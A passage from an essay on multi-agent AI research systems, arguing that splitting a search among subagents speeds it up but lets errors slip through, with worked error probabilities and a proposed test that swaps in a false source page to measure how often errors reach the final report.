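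A developer could object that these baselines don't suit many products, because a vote among agents is no use when none of them can finish the task alone. Anthropic's subagents divide a search that is too large or too slow for one agent, rather than debate a question that each could answer alone. When the task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group found the answers and the single agent failed. Running subagents and their tools in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

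This is a good reason to buy such a system, and it fits the large gains that Kim, Gu and colleagues found when agents divided up financial research. But it only concerns how much work the system can do. Dividing the work can make errors harder to catch, because often only one agent reads the source for a given fact. The lead agent then receives a condensed report, which may leave out signs that the source was unreliable.

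Suppose subagents list the board members of 60 companies, and each company's list has an independent 2% chance of containing an error. The full report then has only a 30% chance of being free of errors. A single agent that runs out of time after 20 companies has clearly failed, whereas the group delivers a complete report that probably contains an unnoticed mistake.

The developer could assign two subagents to each company and have the system recheck any company on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a given company 0.04% of the time. The chance of this happening at least once in the report is 2.4%, and the chance of an undetected error is lower still, because the system would recheck a company if the two mistakes differed. The searches would cost twice as much, and the system would have to recheck two or three companies in a typical report. If both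 subagents relied on the same outdated page, the second search would not catch the error.

A product that divides work among subagents therefore needs a different test from a debate. The developer could replace one true page with a false one, so that one subagent reads it, and measure how often the error reaches the final report. Running the same test on a single agent would show whether dividing the work makes the false page more harmful, provided that agent has the same total number of tokens and can save notes as it works through the task in sequence. Repeating the test on the original group with two subagents on each part would show how much protection a second reader provides.
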